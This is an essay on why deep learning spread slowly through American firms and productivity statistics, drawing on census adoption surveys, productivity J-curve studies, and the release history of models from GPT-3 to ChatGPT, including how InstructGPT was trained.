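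Reliability is also part of ability. If a car has a 99.9% chance of driving each mile without needing help, it will complete a ten-mile trip 99% of the time, but a thousand-mile week of taxi work only 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Cutting its errors tenfold would be rapid research progress and would raise its chance of completing the week to about 90%, which is still too low for a car without a human driver. A field can therefore improve quickly for years without producing anything a cautious company could sell, and this was probably true of driverless cars between 2017 and 2022.

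Hospitals show most directly how the harm an error could do affected AI adoption, because they have tasks that can bear errors and tasks that cannot. Studies reviewed in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that 18.7% of American hospitals had adopted AI tools by 2022, mostly to predict demand for care and to automate scheduling, where a mistake leaves a nurse idle or makes a patient wait longer. But the use of one diagnostic tool suggests that the potential harm from errors was not the only obstacle. Doctors' billing to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, for a program that helps to diagnose heart disease grew more than elevenfold between 2018 and 2022, yet only 17% of the hospitals that performed the necessary scan had adopted it.

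## How few firms used AI, and why productivity figures hardly moved

*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which asked more than 850,000 American firms which technologies they had used in 2017. About 69% replied, and fewer than 6% used AI. Adoption was unusually high among hospitals, nearly one in five of which had AI tools by 2022.

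The survey counted five technologies as AI: machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing (software that handles human language), voice recognition, and automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories and warehouses. It found that 5.8% of firms used at least one of these to produce goods or services, and another 1.1% were testing AI. Machine learning was the most common, at 2.9% of firms, and guided vehicles were the least common, at 0.8%.

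This definition is both too wide and too narrow for judging the use of deep learning. It includes guided vehicles, which can follow a line on the floor without a neural network, but excludes firms that used AI only through another company's service, such as a bakery that advertised on Facebook. The answers also describe 2017, so they show how firms used AI at the start of the period, not what they did with later models.

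AI use was limited, but it extended beyond technology companies. About 12% of firms in both manufacturing and information used AI, compared with about 4% in retail and construction and less than 6% in finance, insurance and real estate. Medical laboratories had one of the highest rates, at over 23%, and the rate was higher in physicians' offices (19%) than among software publishers (nearly 16%). Voice recognition was most common in health care and legal services, where people dictate a lot of notes. Only 2.2% of all firms used AI in more than a quarter of their production. These figures suggest light use across many industries, rather than use for little besides feeds and advertisements.

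### How 6% of firms can employ 18% of workers

McElheran and colleagues also weighted the answers by employment:

employment-weighted rate = workers at firms that use AI / all workers

Weighting firms by their number of workers gives 18.2%, about three times the share of firms that use AI. For example, a town with 98 firms of 10 people and two firms of 200 has 1,380 workers. If five of the small firms and one of the large ones use AI, those six firms are 6% of the total but employ 250 people, or 18% of the town's workers.

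The real economy is even more lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but have only 27% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and have 56% (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The average firm in the 2018 survey had about 21 employees. Since the weighted rate was 3.1 times the unweighted one, the average firm using AI must have had about 66.

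Most firms with more than 5,000 employees used AI, and over a quarter of the largest used it intensively. A small percentage gain, such as one from a recommender system, is worth far more to a firm with large revenue, so we would expect large firms to use AI more even if it worked equally well for every firm. The 18% figure exaggerates workers' contact with AI because it includes everyone at a firm even if only one team uses it.

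By 2021 AI was fairly common in factories. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found some AI in 22.8% of about 28,500 manufacturing plants covered by a compulsory survey, though the rate was far lower when they adjusted for how heavily each plant used it. The 22.8% can't be compared directly with the 12% from four years earlier, because the earlier survey counted firms rather than plants, and a large firm may own dozens of plants.

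### What firms did with much stronger models

In September 2023 the Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the first result as 3.7%. The later figures come from EIG, an American economic research organisation, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

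| When | What the survey asked about | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Five named technologies, in producing goods or services, over the year | 5.8% |
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | The same | 10% |
| November 2025 | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | The same | 17–20% |
| September to October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
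| October to November 2026 | The same, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" | 25.0% |

The drop from 5.8% to 3.7% is almost certainly not a real decline. The older survey named particular technologies and covered a whole year, while the newer one covers two weeks and leaves firms to decide what counts as AI.

Little, if any, of the jump in November 2025 was real growth either. Until the question was reworded that month, a business that used AI only to write marketing copy or sort out its tax records was supposed to answer no. Allen reports that the rate on the old question had risen 3.9 percentage points in a year. Two months at that pace would have added less than one point, but the rate rose by more than seven. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence".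 This second change seems to have made almost no difference to the rate.

Weighting by employment again raises the figure. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Their use was still limited, since 57% of them applied AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

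Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but the data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not representative of American businesses. In a November 2025 survey of executives that Allen cites, firms employing 78% of the workforce used AI. That sample contained far more large firms than the Census Bureau's, and executives may feel some pressure to say their firms use AI. Allen considers the Census survey the best source for the share of businesses that use AI.

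On that measure, only about one firm in five was using AI in early 2026, and about one in four that autumn, even though the models available to them were far better than those of 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) mentions the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids, as an example of what AI was doing for research. Low adoption would be good evidence of weak technology only if strong technology usually spread quickly through firms, and the 2026 surveys suggest that it does not. The low rate in the 2018 survey is therefore weak evidence that AI was not capable at the time.

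Low adoption is still some evidence that progress was weak. Measured with the same survey question, adoption rose from 3.7% to 10% in the two years to September 2025, so better models brought in new users. Part of that rise must be due to convenience, because anyone can type into a chat program, whereas a firm that wanted machine learning in 2017 usually needed its own data and someone who knew how to use it. Many small firms may also have had little use for AI. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and a three-person roofing company could go without very good software for years and lose little.

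### Productivity growth from 2017 to 2022

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, should have risen unusually fast if AI had transformed production. The table uses annual figures from *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Years | Average growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1994–2004 | 2.9% a year |
| 2004–2016 | 1.5% a year |
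| 2012–2017 | 1.0% a year |
| 2017–2022 | 1.9% a year |

Productivity growth was faster than in the five years before, but well short of the boom that followed the spread of computers and the internet. It was also very uneven: productivity rose 5.5% in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels, where output per hour is low, and fell 1.6% in 2022. Swings of that size would hide a modest effect from AI.

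Suppose AI raised output per hour by 5% at every firm that used it, which is more than most of the gains that Google and Alibaba reported for their ranking systems. If those firms employed 18% of workers, total productivity would rise by 0.18 × 5%, or 0.9%. Spread over five years, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Even if the share of workers at AI-using firms had doubled by 2022, the effect would have stayed below 0.4 percentage points a year. Aggregate productivity figures can therefore rule out a revolution in these years, but they can't show whether AI was useful at the few firms that used it.

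### What GDP leaves out

Official output figures can also miss gains that did happen. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of final goods and services, such as bread. It leaves out intermediate goods, which are used up in making something else, such as the flour a bakery buys, because the price of the bread already includes the flour.

Advertising is mostly an intermediate service. Suppose a shoemaker sells a pair of shoes for $100 and pays Facebook $10 to find the buyer. The sale adds $100 to GDP, of which $10 is Facebook's contribution. If better ranking lets Facebook charge $12 and the shoes still cost $100, GDP stays the same and $2 moves from the shoemaker to Facebook. Output rises only if people buy more shoes in total, or if the shoemaker can make them with less work.

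Better advertising can also move customers from one firm to another. Suppose two shops each sell 1,000 pairs of shoes a year, and 50 buyers switch to the second shop because an improved system showed them its advertisement. A live test would correctly show that the second shop's sales rose by 5%, but the two shops together would still sell 2,000 pairs. Nobody knows how much of the sales increase in published tests came from such switching. Since advertising was the period's biggest commercial use of deep learning, this could explain how AI earned large sums for a few companies and added little to national output.

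Free services cause a different problem, because the accounts have no price for them. If a woman uses Google Translate for a translation she would have paid $50 for, she has the same translation and $50 to spend on something else, but the accounts record only what she buys with the $50. In 2016 and 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues offered Facebook users real money to give it up for a month, and the typical user wanted between about $38 and $48. That is several times what Facebook earned from an American user in a month. But it is the value of the whole service, and most of that value would surely have remained with a worse ranking system.

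Quality is also hard to count. Statisticians work out real output by dividing spending by a price index:

real output = spending / price index

If this year's $800 phone is worth 5% more to buyers than last year's $800 phone, real output has risen by 5%. That gain appears in the figures only if statisticians treat the improvement as a fall in price. They try to do this for phones, but a search engine that gets better at handling questions has no price to adjust.

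AI is particularly hard to find in the accounts. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, point out that the US national accounts have no line for AI, and they had to estimate its effect indirectly. (BEA is the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts.)

Faulty measurement can explain only part of the slowdown in productivity growth. The accounts have always missed some quality improvements and free services, so this error makes growth look slower only if it gets larger. The economist Chad Syverson argued in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 was much too big to be explained this way. He noted that it had occurred in dozens of countries, regardless of how much digital technology they used, and had reduced US output by roughly $3 trillion a year, far more than published estimates of the value of free online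 services.

### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thirty years later, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson described the same puzzle for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*. Programs were matching people at recognising images and speech, but productivity growth had fallen by about half.

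Writing in 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson considered four explanations for why productivity figures had hardly moved. The hopes for AI might be false. The gains might be real but missing from the statistics. A few firms might be capturing the gains while others wasted effort fighting over them, leaving little for the economy as a whole. Or the gains might need time, because firms had to reorganise before they could use the technology well. They thought this delay was the most important explanation. The transformer was only a few months old, so their view was largely a prediction.

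They treat AI as a general purpose technology, one with many uses across all sorts of production, like electricity or the computer. Syverson still called this "plausibly" true of AI in a paper for EIG (2026). Such technologies have often been slow to raise productivity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) puts the lag for major technologies at up to 20 or 30 years.

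### The productivity J-curve

In 2021 the same three economists modelled this idea of delay as the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general purpose technology has to clean its data, retrain its staff and redesign its work. This reorganisation is an investment, since it costs money now and pays off later, but the accounts, which count a new machine as investment, treat most of it as an ordinary running cost. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising and too high once they benefit. On a graph it dips and then climbs, which gives the curve its J shape.

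Take a company with 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, five of them stop making goods and prepare the company for an AI system. In the third year they go back to their old jobs, and the system raises everyone's output by 8%.

| Year | Goods produced | Unmeasured investment | Full output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | – | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
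| 1 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $10.0 million | $95,000 |
| 2 | $9.5 million | $0.5 million | $10.0 million | $95,000 |
| 3 | $10.8 million | – | $10.8 million | $108,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% in the first year, although the workers are as productive as before. In the third year it rises by 13.7%, while full output rises by only 8%. Part of that 8% is the return on the $1 million the company spent on preparation.

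The 2021 paper estimated that total factor productivity, which is output divided by labour and capital combined, was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than the official figures showed. The estimate covers investment connected with computer hardware and software in general, most of which had nothing to do with deep learning, so it is not strong evidence of hidden gains from AI.

Unmeasured investment would have had to be implausibly large to hide much growth between 2017 and 2022. To hide half a percentage point of growth a year, it would have had to rise by 0.5% of output every year, adding up to 2.5% of output after five years. In the United States in 2022, that would have been over $600 billion. If all of it came from firms that employed 18% of workers and produced 18% of output, those firms would have been spending about 14% of their output on preparing for AI. The J-curve may describe individual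 firms well, but it probably hid only a small part of national growth in these years.

### The latest figures

If productivity had been in the dip of a J-curve, it should have climbed afterwards, and to some extent it has. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% a year between 2022 and 2025, according to FRED's *Private Business Sector*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and an annual rate of 4.9% in that quarter, the highest since 2020. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

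Economists disagree about how much of the recent improvement in productivity comes from AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the improvement mostly began before generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes pictures. Imas changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision, and argues in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains were beginning to show.

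Jason Furman, a former White House economist, told 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point of the roughly 14% growth in productivity since 2019. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD denied that there had been any AI miracle. By his calculations, the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, so it must have come from things like more equipment per worker. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), however, reported a preliminary rise of 0.8% in total factor productivity in 2025, about a third of that year's growth in output per hour.

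A productivity improvement that began before generative AI could be a delayed effect of the AI of 2017 to 2022, but the national figures cannot separate that effect from other causes. The pandemic also changed how people worked in those years, and firms had been moving to cloud computing and other software that relied little on deep learning.

### Whether the technology simply did little

The simplest explanation for flat productivity is that AI did not do much. Deep learning often improved on older methods by only a few per cent. In McElheran and colleagues' study of manufacturing plants in 2021, the barriers that managers mentioned most were cost and the lack of an applicable use, ahead of a shortage of expertise. Managers who saw no use for AI may have missed one, but they may also have been right. The 2018 survey also supports this explanation, because few firms were even testing AI.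 More would probably have been running trials if many had believed that AI was valuable but hard to introduce.

Defenders of the J-curve can answer any disappointing figure by saying that the gains will come later. That makes the theory hard to refute with national statistics, but researchers can test it with firms' own records. If the technology worked but needed time, early adopters should become less productive at first, spend visibly on reorganisation, and later overtake similar firms that did not adopt. If it did little, they should show an early loss with no later gain, or no change at all. The later gain should also appear without any new technology, since a firm that bought machine vision in 2018 and a chatbot in 2023 might owe all its improvement to the chatbot.

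Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the rest of the economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). One would expect gains to appear there first, since information firms use AI the most. But this is evidence about models that came after 2022, and it is compatible with earlier models having done almost nothing.

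### Tests of the J-curve on firms

The best test so far comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which combines surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 with records of their performance up to 2022. The data are too early for ChatGPT to explain the results.

McElheran and colleagues found that total factor productivity was 1.33% lower where an index of AI use was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Struggling plants could have been more likely to try AI, which would distort that comparison, so the researchers also used a statistical method that isolates differences in adoption unrelated to a plant's prospects. This gave a productivity loss of about 44%, but the figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting, and the researchers do not think it is typical. Because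 it is so much larger than the simple comparison, it is probably best read as a sign that the direction is right but the size is uncertain.

Growth came later, and among younger plants the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, that difference was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. These results leave out businesses that closed during the period, which makes adoption look safer than it was.

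The dip in these factories reflected a real disruption to production. Stocks of half-finished goods piled up, firms bought more robots and cut jobs, and profits fell. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well before. The dip in the 2021 model is somewhat different, because workers there are as productive as ever and the statistics leave out part of what they make. The study therefore supports the claim that AI took time to raise productivity, but gives less support to the claim that official figures left out the gains.

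*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, is much weaker evidence. It dates each bank's adoption from its first mention of generative AI in filings to the financial regulator. It reports that the banks' return on assets, relative to the comparison group, was falling before that date and then rose by 0.4 percentage points in the same quarter, which it interprets as a J-curve. But return on assets measures profit, not productivity, and a bank can mention AI long before or after it starts to use it. The gain also came too fast for a J-curve, because a bank that needs years to reorganise should not recover in the quarter when it first mentions AI. The decline that started before adoption may also have some other cause.

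Most firms report that AI has neither lowered nor raised their productivity. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI themselves for an average of an hour and a half a week. Although 69% of their firms used AI, about nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity in the past three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. Furman describes American firms similarly: a few are losing productivity while they learn to use AI, perhaps 10% have learned to use it well, and most have hardly started.

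## Why laboratory results were slow to become public products

Before ChatGPT, the laboratories with the strongest language and image models released them late or to very few people, which limited what firms could adopt. The release gap is the time between a laboratory developing a capability and the public being able to use it. Long gaps would help explain why research was so far ahead of products, but only if the systems were ready for use when the gaps began.

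### How long the public waited

| System | First shown | First outside users | Open to the public | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text) | May 2020 | June 2020 | November 2021 | 18 months |
| LaMDA (conversation) | May 2021 | August 2022 | March 2023, as Bard, with a waiting list | 22 months |
| Codex (computer code) | June 2021 | June 2021 | June 2022 | 12 months |
| DALL-E 2 (pictures) | April 2022 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Under 6 months |
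| Stable Diffusion (pictures) | 10 August 2022 | 10 August 2022 | 22 August 2022 | 12 days |
| Galactica (scientific text) | 15 November 2022 | 15 November 2022 | 15 November 2022; withdrawn after two days | None |

Two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI (2020) began a private trial of its API, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. Most people who wanted access joined a waiting list, which OpenAI (2021) removed on 18 November 2021, citing better safeguards. By then the company had added a content filter and versions of the model that followed instructions better, so it spent part of the wait developing the product.

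Google kept its chatbots private for longer. Meena, announced in January 2020, scored 79% on a measure of how often its replies were sensible and specific, against 86% for people, but Google never let the public try it. LaMDA followed in May 2021. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA could think and feel like a young child, so people were arguing about whether it was conscious before almost anyone outside Google could use it. Fortune (2022) reports that Google fired Lemoine in July for breaking its security policies. Small groups got limited access to LaMDA that August, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that it was still in a test environment when ChatGPT appeared.

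Codex reached users much sooner. GitHub previewed Copilot, which ran on Codex, about a week before OpenAI published its paper on the model. More than 1.2 million programmers tried the preview before GitHub released it to the public for $10 a month. A programmer reads and tests each suggestion anyway, so Copilot could often be wrong and still be useful.

OpenAI let people into DALL-E 2 slowly at first. In May 2022, it said it would admit up to 1,000 new users a week (*DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). At that rate, admitting a million people would have taken about 19 years. In July, the company introduced charges and began inviting a million people from the waiting list. When it dropped the list in September, it reported that 1.5 million users were making over 2 million pictures a day (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

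By then Stable Diffusion was available to anyone with a suitable computer. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had received it first, and that it lacked DALL-E 2's filters against pictures of public figures. Meta went further with Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers and other texts, by opening a public demonstration on the day it announced the model. Users soon got it to write confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia article about bears in space, and Meta took the demonstration down on 17 November, 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

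### What each answer cost

Gwern gave neural translation as an example of a delay caused by cost. In 2014 Google researchers had a neural translator that slightly outscored an older phrase-based system on a public test, but Google Translate did not switch to neural translation until 2016. He argued that a free service with hundreds of millions of users can offer only translations that cost almost nothing, so Google had to wait for its own chips. Google's 2016 paper partly supports him. A server with ordinary processors took 1,322 seconds to translate about 6,000 sentences, and Google's new chip took 384. But Google had also improved the network a good deal in those two years, so some of the delay was ordinary research.

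The prices OpenAI charged developers give a rough idea of what a free chatbot would have cost. Someone who asked ten questions a day, at 500 tokens per exchange, would use 150,000 tokens a month.

| Model and date | Price per 1,000 tokens | Monthly bill for this user |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, 2021 | 6 cents | $9.00 |
| Largest GPT-3, September 2022 | 2 cents | $3.00 |
| ChatGPT's model, March 2023 | 0.2 cents | $0.30 |

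Facebook earned about $3.30 a month from its average user in 2022. A chatbot that earned the same from advertising would have lost money at the first price, roughly broken even at the second and made a good profit at the third. OpenAI's prices may have been higher or lower than its costs, but cost was still a good reason not to offer GPT-3 free to the world in 2020.

The cost of running models was a weaker reason by 2022. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* announced in March 2023 that the company had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December. OpenAI had therefore launched ChatGPT when it cost ten times as much to run as it did three months later, and much of the saving came only after millions of people were using it.

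Cost was a constraint for DALL-E 2. NPR (2022), which had early access, reported a limit of 50 images a day to reduce the strain on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) lists a price of $15 for about 460 images, or 3.3 cents each. The number of users passed a million after OpenAI began charging, but it had also improved its filters by then, so the charges may not fully explain the growth.

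### Fear for reputation

Two of Google's leaders have since said that the company held back its chatbot out of caution. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave a slightly different account in October 2025. In NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he says that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later, but that it still had many problems and people would not have accepted it from Google. He also thought Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

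Both men had reason to prefer an account in which Google nearly had the product. Pichai's account also mixes two explanations, since a chatbot with many problems is partly a weak chatbot. In terms of the error-tolerance rule, Google and OpenAI may have had the same error rate p but very different levels of harm per error c.

Bard's debut suggests that a chatbot's public mistakes could harm a large, established company more than a startup. In February 2023, an advertisement showed Bard giving a false answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. ChatGPT had been making similar mistakes for two months while its popularity grew. Microsoft had already had trouble with a public chatbot in 2016, when users taught Tay to post racist messages and the company withdrew it within a day.

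Two of LaMDA's builders, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, and Daniel De Freitas, who had led Meena, left Google in 2021, reportedly because they were frustrated that it would not release their chatbot. Their start-up, Character.AI, opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022. They needed less than a year, even though they had to build a new model, which suggests that Google's unwillingness to release the chatbot was a bigger obstacle than the technology. Character.AI also chose a use in which errors mattered less than in a search engine, since it presented its chatbots as fictional characters and warned that they made things up.

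### Little reason to hurry

Search advertising brought Google about $162 billion in 2022. Compared with a page of links, a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements and costs more to run. OpenAI had no such income to protect. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reported from company documents that OpenAI expected less than $30 million of revenue in 2022 and a loss of about $545 million.

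Google moved quickly once it had a competitor. It announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, and opened it to the first public users on 21 March. Google did this in under four months, so it had not been waiting for a scientific breakthrough. But Bard was clearly worse than ChatGPT at first, which fits Brin's admission that Google had underinvested after publishing the transformer. That underinvestment was changing by October 2022, when large language models already accounted for nearly a third of the computing on one group of Google's training chips.

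Gwern also argued that large companies discourage competitors. Since Google Translate was free, he thought, a firm that sold only neural translation would struggle to make money, and Google had little to gain from selling a better version. DeepL is a good counterexample, since the free service evidently left room for a better product, at least for businesses that cared about quality. The German company launched a neural translator in August 2017, began selling subscriptions in 2018, and was valued at about $1 billion by early 2023.

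### Access through a paid interface

OpenAI gave three reasons in June 2020 for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of letting people download it. Charging for access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. OpenAI also reviewed each application before launch. It considered open-ended applications, which let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt, "especially susceptible to misuse". ChatGPT, which later made the technology famous, fits that description, so outside developers would have had particular trouble getting a similar product approved.

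Jason Rohrer's Project December let people design their own chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI asked Rohrer to add filters and monitoring, he refused, and he lost access to GPT-3. A maker of videos about GPT-3 told Voicebot that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it", which he meant as praise for putting safety before money (*OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, 2021).

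Stable Diffusion is the best test of how much restricted access mattered. It did roughly the same job as DALL-E 2, which no outside developer could build on until a few customers began testing an API in September 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* put the whole model online under a licence that allowed commercial use. The model needed only 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, listed what people had made within a week: a program with menus and buttons for running the model at home, a method for turning crude drawings into detailed pictures, and a demonstration of a Photoshop plugin. These were demonstrations more than finished products, but DALL-E 2 had led to nothing like them in over four months.

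Free access did much less for language models. In July 2022 about a thousand volunteer researchers released BLOOM, a language model as large as GPT-3 that anyone could download, but no comparable burst of products followed. BLOOM needed around 350 gigabytes of memory, about fifty times as much as Stable Diffusion, so hardly anyone could run it at home. It was also poor at following instructions. Open access therefore helped most when a model already worked well and people could afford to run it.

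### Whether there were too few developers

It is hard to believe that a shortage of people who could apply GPT-3 kept it out of products. Gwern gave that explanation at about this time for deep learning in general, which he claimed had so far been applied to almost nothing. But OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access to GPT-3 by that September. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reports that the model had tens of thousands of developers by March 2021, but that only a little over 300 apps were using it. Even with only 10,000 developers, that is at most about three apps for every 100 of them. OpenAI's reviews may have stopped some apps, and many developers were probably only experimenting, but a good number must have found that GPT-3 did not work well enough for their purposes.

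Gwern's explanation is more convincing for specialised fields. He doubted that weather forecasting had many deep learning experts, and pointed to a promising new forecasting model that seemed to be one person's hobby project. Others in the same discussion thought that the few teams that understood large models preferred to work on the next research result, since turning a model into a product takes months of dull engineering.

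### How OpenAI taught GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. Someone who typed a question might get an answer or a list of similar questions, because a web page could plausibly continue either way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback to create the InstructGPT models.

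1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 requests, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, and training adjusted the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

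The reward model gives each answer a number r. The difference between two numbers predicts which answer a person will prefer:

chance that people prefer A to B = σ(r_A − r_B)

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.3, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted chance that the contractor prefers A is about 77%. Training lowers the loss −log(σ(r_preferred − r_other)). Here the loss is 0.26 if the contractor did prefer A and 1.46 if the contractor preferred B, so a wrong prediction changes the weights much more. Ranking saves work because one list of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

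In the third step the model could learn to write strange text that happened to get a high score. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from the one that imitated the contractors:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(P_new / P_old)

P_new and P_old are the probabilities that the two models give to the same answer, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Contractors then compared answers to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, and they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should add nothing to the source, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of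 the training data, had similar preferences. The two main training runs took 1.8% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

The small model probably didn't contain more knowledge than the large one. GPT-3 apparently contained a lot of knowledge that was missing from its answers to simple requests. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-3 a better prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and added the best text they found to every request. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT, but only 71% of the time.

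The reward model's formula converts a preference rate p into a difference in quality of log(p/(1 − p)), so 85% becomes 1.73 and 71% becomes 0.90. By this measure, a good prompt closed about half of the gap by drawing on ability GPT-3 already had, which a skilful user could do without further training. The rest required training, or at least a better prompt than two people could find in an hour.

On older public benchmarks, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3 and sometimes worse, because the feedback training lowered several of its scores. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training text, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. It also still made some mistakes, such as answering questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, for example, it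 gave several possible reasons.

### Why ChatGPT succeeded

OpenAI's staff did not expect much from ChatGPT. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000 users, but a million people signed up in five days. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January.

ChatGPT's makers did not consider it a scientific advance. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model" and pointed out that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. But he also described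 making the model do what people wanted as "amazing progress". Liam Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a great deal.

ChatGPT combined a better base model, training on human feedback, a chat interface and free access. Earlier services had some of these features but not others, so comparing them can show roughly what each feature contributed.

| Service | Large base model | Training on human rankings | Public chat page | Free |
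|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | Yes | No | No | No |
| InstructGPT, January 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | Trial credit |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Yes, improved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had 175 billion weights and was free to anyone in the United States, but it is best remembered for telling journalists that Donald Trump was still president and for insulting Meta's chief executive. A large model with a free chat page was therefore not enough to make a successful public product. ChatGPT had shown some lasting appeal in private testing, when about 10% of the early testers used it every day, according to The Verge (2024).

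InstructGPT had nearly everything ChatGPT had except the chat page, and the public ignored it. Price can't have been the main reason, since new API customers got $18 of free credit, enough for at least 200,000 words. But they had to open a developer account, and the page for trying the model was designed for testing software. Chat also made the model more useful, because someone who got a poor answer could say what was wrong with it instead of starting again. When OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription in February 2023, enough people paid to show that free access was only part of the attraction.

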